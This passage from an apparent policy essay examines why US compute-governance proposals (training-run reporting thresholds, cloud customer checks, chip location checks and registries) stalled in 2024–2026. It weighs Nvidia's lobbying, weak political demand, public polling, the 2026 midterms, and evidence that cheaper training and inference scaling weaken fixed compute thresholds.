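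GAIN's path fits the argument that industry resistance stopped these proposals. The best reply from those who blame a lack of demand is that the White House did not want the bill, so it might well have failed even if Nvidia had stayed silent. That reply is hard to refute, but it works only if "demand" means the president's demand, since the Senate had already approved the text.

### Nvidia's spending and access

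Nvidia spent $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Its number of lobbyists grew from four to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association spent $1.8 million in 2025, the most in its history. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight puts Nvidia's 2025 spending higher, at $6 million, up from $640,000 in 2024, and its spending in the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

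Nvidia spent relatively little on lobbying in 2024, when Commerce had open proposals on cloud customers and large clusters. CBS News reports that the company's spending rose after the Biden administration tightened controls on chip sales to China in December 2024. The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to efforts to deny chips to China, and there is little sign that oversight of AI development ever worried it.

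However, total lobbying spending is a poor guide to who wins. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, or at least $8 million in 2025. That is more than either estimate for Nvidia, yet Microsoft was on the losing side over GAIN. All these companies also lobby on many other subjects, which for Nvidia in the summer of 2026 included 6G networks and quantum computing.

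Access to officials may have mattered more. Two people familiar with the contacts told CBS News that Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeff Kessler, who leads BIS, several times a day. A former Commerce official said people inside the department believed these efforts had led it to put Nvidia's success before national security. The sources are anonymous, and some clearly dislike Teter. Nvidia said that he "engages in respectful back-and-forth", and the department did not comment.

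If the former official is right, the two arguments overlap. A company can defeat a measure by persuading an agency to stop wanting it, and to outsiders the result looks like a lack of demand. This is probably the best answer that people who blame industry resistance can give to the silence around some proposals.

Officials can also agree with a company on the merits. Huang argues that shutting American firms out of China strengthens Chinese rivals, and that selling there keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Sacks argued similarly for selling more chips. "Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US," in *The Korea Times*, sets out the objections. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that China would build its own chip industry in any case, and that American chips would help it in the meantime. Nvidia reported in August that the Chinese government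 had restricted purchases of some H200s, which suggests that Beijing also saw the danger of dependence.

Nvidia had been among the strongest opponents of curbs on remote access, according to a report by The Information that The Korea Times relayed. BIS announced its remote-access rule in mid-November 2026, a few days after Huang resigned and before the board brought him back. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already revealed on 9 November, eleven days after the spying allegations emerged, that the White House was adding remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act. The allegations had by then both weakened Nvidia and alarmed officials, so the episode doesn't show whether the curbs advanced because Nvidia had less influence or because officials were more worried.

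### A year in which nobody finished the cloud rule

The missing-demand argument does not easily explain why the 2024 cloud proposal was not adopted. The officials who wrote it stayed in power for almost a year after publishing it but did not finalize it.

Less than a year may not have been long enough to write the rules, but Commerce did produce the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule by January 2025, which makes this explanation less convincing. BIS had staff who could write a complicated regulation, and it used them mainly to control where chips went. Oversight seems to have been a lower priority even under Biden, and the change of president seems to have made it no priority at all.

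The evidence that industry resistance stopped the rule is also weak. Cloud companies had the means to fight it, since Microsoft and Google were each spending millions of dollars a quarter on lobbying, but no public account shows a cloud company persuading officials to shelve it. Such evidence could still emerge, perhaps from former officials, and it would change the assessment of this proposal more than of any other.

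### Support in both parties, and no law

Missing demand is a weaker explanation for why location checks were not adopted. The Chip Security Act had sponsors in both parties from May 2025 and no recorded opposition in committee, yet it was still not law more than eighteen months later. Industry resistance would be expected to produce this pattern, including the longer deadline and the acceptance of audits.

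In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration to press Congress to drop provisions from the defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They mainly targeted the AI Overwatch Act but also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. Industry officials said some of the legislation would be hard to implement. This is fairly direct evidence that chip makers tried to soften the legislation, but the lobbying came too late to explain the concessions of 2025 and March 2026.

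Much of the delay can be explained by how Congress works. Most bills never become law, whether or not a company fights them. It is easy for legislators to vote for a popular bill in committee, but much harder to find time for it on the House floor or to hold up a defence bill to keep it in. Until late 2026 few leaders seemed willing to do either. The Business Times reports that most Republicans stayed quiet when GAIN was dropped in 2025, whereas in November 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions.

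There was some demand for location checks, but it was weak, so little resistance was enough to stop them. Both arguments therefore help explain this case. Nvidia, the most valuable company in the world, could oppose the bill more easily because the White House would not endorse it, and legislators had less reason to insist on it when both Nvidia and the White House were unenthusiastic.

### A worried public and few sponsors

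By the autumn of 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More regulation had the support of 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans. About 60% of Americans had already wanted it in December 2025, when Trump moved against the state laws. Navigator also found that AI ranked behind inflation and the economy, which helps to explain how a president could ignore such a large majority.

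The public's priorities were nearly the reverse of the government's actions. An Associated Press and NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked what the government should treat as extremely or very important. About eight in ten chose keeping AI under human control, and a little under half chose competing with China. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and 77% wanted to slow or pause the development of powerful systems so that someone could assess their safety. But 69% also thought it important to keep competing with China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that a large majority supported the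 standards even though the question mentioned that they could slow development.

These answers do not amount to demand for compute monitoring, because someone can want AI kept under human control without having a view on whether a data centre should report its chips to BIS. The company leaders who called for pacing in 2026 did not create that demand either, since their most concrete commitment was to let outside evaluators into their offices. There was no federal bill on training-run reports for chip or cloud companies to defeat, so missing demand explains the lack of federal action better than industry opposition does.

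Its opponents can answer that companies met the demand with something less burdensome. On 29 September six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A legislator under pressure from worried voters could point to the accord as progress, which may partly explain why the proposals were not adopted. However, Trump had just ruled out slowing the industry down, so a voluntary accord may have been the most he would accept from anyone.

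### What the elections changed

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 weakened the idea that technology money decides AI policy. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million, but the side their political groups backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. More than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Many Democrats took the result as a mandate to act against the industry, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

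AI money went to both sides of the fight over regulation. Public First, a group that Anthropic helped fund and that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a June Democratic primary, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

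Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Chip restrictions might attract that many, since both Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries want them in the defence bill. Oversight of AI developers would be harder to pass. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

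Trahan's new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. A business group's plan for the new Congress includes incident reports, liability rules and a power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Neither would require a register of clusters or reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. So far, the new sponsors of oversight want developers to report on their models and accidents, and have left chip policy to people worried about China.

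## Did flaws in the proposals stop them?

The new sponsors prefer reports on models and accidents, perhaps because compute no longer looks like a good way to find dangerous AI. If so, some of the proposals may have failed because they were flawed, whatever companies and presidents wanted.

Engineers can improve a design that isn't ready, such as a location check that flags too many honest owners, but they can't fix a reporting threshold when dangerous models can now be trained without reaching it.

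### What the proposals assume

The argument that the proposals are flawed has five steps:

1. They assume that a dangerous model takes a very large amount of compute to train.
2. They assume that this compute goes into one run that an outsider can identify.
3. They assume that the chips come from a few suppliers whom cooperating governments can control.
4. All three assumptions have weakened since 2023.
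5. So even a perfectly built system would miss some of the models it was meant to catch.

Barnett (2026) makes a similar point in *The Closing Window*. He works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty against superintelligence. He argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold stay harmless.

The dispute is over the last step. A rule can remain useful even when an assumption behind it has weakened considerably, and some of the proposals don't need all three assumptions.

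### Better models from smaller runs

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how developers trained their models. Every earlier GPT model had used more compute than the one before.

This is because developers changed how they train models. They first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then improve it in post-training. Until about September 2024, most used roughly 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then let developers cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and the same $2 million to post-train.

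Had GPT-5 followed the earlier pattern, pre-training it would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's estimate for the actual run is about a fifteenth of that. A table that Epoch AI published in May 2026 sets such estimates beside scores on its capability index, which combines results from many tests:

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Capability score |
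|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Only Grok 4 was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for Biden's reporting duty. If that duty had still been in force in August 2025, it would probably not have covered OpenAI's best model. Kimi K2.5, from a Chinese company, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 but was trained with little more than a quarter of the compute, which also put it below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

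Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative", and the scores of the last four models are within each other's margins of error. The index measures general ability rather than danger. Even so, if compute were a very good guide to ability, these errors would be unlikely to hide it, since Grok 4 probably took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. A government that used compute to spot a dangerous model at the frontier might have only a few months before a similar one was free to download. The newsletter Interconnects puts the gap at three to seven months since early 2025, but warns that the tests use simple set-ups that may not show what the models do in real products.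 In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which worry governments more than average test scores do.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but researchers disagree widely about how fast. An influential older estimate, covering 2012 to 2023, was that the compute needed fell by a factor of about three each year.

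In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year. They modelled capability as *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*, where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. This gives a yearly factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9. The result is very sensitive to *k*, which they could measure in only three families of models, and their full range was from 1 to 50.

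MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how the results were averaged. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. These estimates may be too high, partly because developers prepare newer models for the public tests used to measure ability. But MIRI had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since rapid progress makes its own proposed treaty harder to enforce.

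The range matters a great deal for a fixed threshold. A cluster at the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 is about 43 times too big for it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the same capability will fit after ln(43)/ln(*r*) years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the run fits |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 years 5 months |
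| 6 times | 2 years 1 month |
| 20 times | 1 year 3 months |
| 60 times | 11 months |

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, and the 2023 order required Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. But each cut would bring in more developers, including many with harmless projects. Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

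### Compute that a threshold doesn't count

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that increasing inference by one order of magnitude improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, would then perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8).

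Ord adds that many methods stop helping after a certain amount of extra inference. Still, OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi likewise argues that models below the threshold can match frontier models with extra inference.

Including inference in the threshold would be complicated. A developer trains a model once, but its users decide how much inference to use on each task, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, finds that the American, European and British thresholds all ignore inference. Ansari also expects customer checks to be harder for inference, because providers receive many small automated requests instead of a few large contracts.

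Reinforcement learning may also make total training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the compute spent on reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months. An operation spent on reasoning training may improve a model much more than one spent on pre-training, so two runs with the same combined total could produce very different models.

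A run may also be spread over more than one cluster. OpenAI had to do this with GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, whose remarks Lockwood reproduces in *GPT 4.5*. A company that links its own clusters is still easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from decentralised training, which pools scattered hardware, and leaves open whether low-communication methods can keep up with the largest developers. A cautious regulator would plan for these methods to improve somewhat, but scattered training is so far a weaker objection to the proposals than cheaper training.

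### Chips made in China

The assumption about suppliers has proved more accurate, at least outside China. Chip production was still concentrated in a few factories and suppliers when Barnett wrote in August 2026. A way of making chips without giant factories would change that, but new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

China has the money to build its own supply of AI chips and a strong reason to do so, which American controls have strengthened. Good figures on its output are hard to find. In June 2025 Jeff Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That was less than a quarter of the nearly 900,000 American chips that the Trump administration later approved for Chinese companies in about six months. Huawei has probably expanded since, so Kessler's estimate is a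 poor guide to late 2026. He also had some interest in showing that the controls worked.

In practice, Huawei can sell chips inside China without an American licence. Those chips have no Nvidia key to answer a location check, and Huawei would not enter them in an American registry. If a Malaysian data centre used Huawei chips to serve its Chinese customers, BIS's remote-access rule would give American officials little control over that part of its business. Every Chinese chip that replaces an American one therefore reduces the computing power these measures can cover, however well they work on Nvidia's products.

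International monitoring would be less affected, because China would be a party and could declare what its factories produce, though the United States would still want to check the declaration. Barnett expects trouble over chips in military data centres, which states may refuse to open to inspectors even if they have nothing to hide. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips.

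### Why compute still matters

Cheaper training has not reduced the demand for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4, and that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run shrank. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but it made that forecast a year before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

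An efficient algorithm is useful to everyone who has it, but a developer with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can run it at a larger scale and try many more experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Counting chips would include that compute, while counting only the final training run leaves it out.

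Chips also limit how many copies of a model can work at once. Ord points out that if a developer gets its best results by using 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. So the shift to inference weakens the case for counting training operations but strengthens the case for knowing who holds the chips.

The strength of this reply depends on the danger. A country that wants millions of AI systems to do research or run its armed forces needs a great many chips, so controlling chips would slow it down. But someone who wants help with one biological weapon may need only one copy of a capable model. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few, so controlling large stocks of chips would do little to stop that person.

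### Unequal damage

The duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations was the most flawed of the proposals, because it relied entirely on a compute threshold that some leading models now fall below. The AI half of the 2024 cloud proposal had the same weakness, though Commerce never set its threshold. The proposal's identity checks would work equally well whatever the customer was training.

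Verifying that a training run stayed below a cap is of little use if models below the cap are dangerous. However, verification methods that account for all the work a data centre does could also help enforce other rules, such as a ban on running certain models. Barnett suggests this kind of monitoring if somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, but he thinks it could be prohibitively difficult because even small clusters would need watching.

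Improvements in algorithms weaken location checks and chip registries much less, because they don't change where a chip is. But each missing chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve, so a regulator can tolerate fewer missing chips. CNAS designed its random inspections to detect 10,000 missing chips out of a million. If algorithms improve sixfold in a year, about 1,700 chips could do what 10,000 did before. To be 90% confident of finding at least one of those, BIS would need about 1,400 checks instead of 229. That would be more expensive but still possible, at least for a few years.

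The proposals that BIS adopted or Nvidia carried out voluntarily are among those with less serious flaws. They also served the aim of keeping chips from China, which explains why they were chosen at least as well as the soundness of their designs does.

### Authors who changed their proposals

MIRI's 2025 treaty draft would require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. In a later MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concluded that a developer could exceed the draft's training cap with groups below that size. Rahman proposed amending the registration rule to count the chips' memory as well as their speed. Barnett suggests a similar memory limit as one possible response.

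The regime Barnett describes would also restrict research, including work on more efficient general-purpose AI and on distributed training. Governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a reason to restrict research as well as chips. Its analysis suggests that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms.

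Others made smaller changes. Ord suggested keeping a high threshold for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to use a lot of inference. He conceded that this would be more complicated. Ansari followed his April 2026 survey of hardware controls with the September one on inference, and now treats training thresholds as a first filter. Some researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had helped write the 2024 case for compute governance, but the centre's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* acknowledged that the assumptions behind the thresholds "may be breaking down".

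None of these authors abandoned compute governance. Most of their fixes would have governments monitor smaller clusters, more kinds of work or even people, which would make the proposals more effective but probably harder to get adopted.

### What officials said at the time

The clearest official decision to cite this flaw was Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have placed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train, the thresholds given in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would also have covered companies that provided the computing power. Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more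 dangerous.

Newsom's argument was respectable when he made it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who had called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" that summer. But the argument may not have been his real reason for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill with a lower threshold, or none. In his veto message, Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, and a broader law would have held it back more.

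Governor Newsom's later conduct supports the sceptics. In 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires transparency and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold he had criticised. The evidence against that threshold was stronger by then, but the flaw was evidently not serious enough to stop him from signing a lighter law. The European Union also kept its own threshold.

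The flaw, that compute tracks capability imperfectly, is harder to connect to federal decisions. The order that revoked Biden's reporting duty in January 2025 cancelled 78 orders and memoranda and gave no reason specific to AI. When Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it objected to the rule's complexity and burden, which don't depend on how well compute tracks capability. Industry's objections to the Chip Security Act concerned feasibility and foreign competition.

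The dates also make it less likely that the flaw stopped the proposals. Comments on the cloud proposal closed in April 2024, months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. Nearly all the measurements that now make the thresholds look weak were published after Trump revoked the reporting requirement. Researchers had warned of the problem in general terms since at least February 2024, so officials could have known about it, but not how quickly it would grow.

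The flaw could have more influence on what Congress does next. A legislator drafting an oversight bill in 2027 will have a good technical reason to ask for incident reports instead of operation counts. However, California's second law also left out duties on the companies that supply computing power, even though this evidence does not discredit those duties and Newsom's veto message had raised no specific objection to them.
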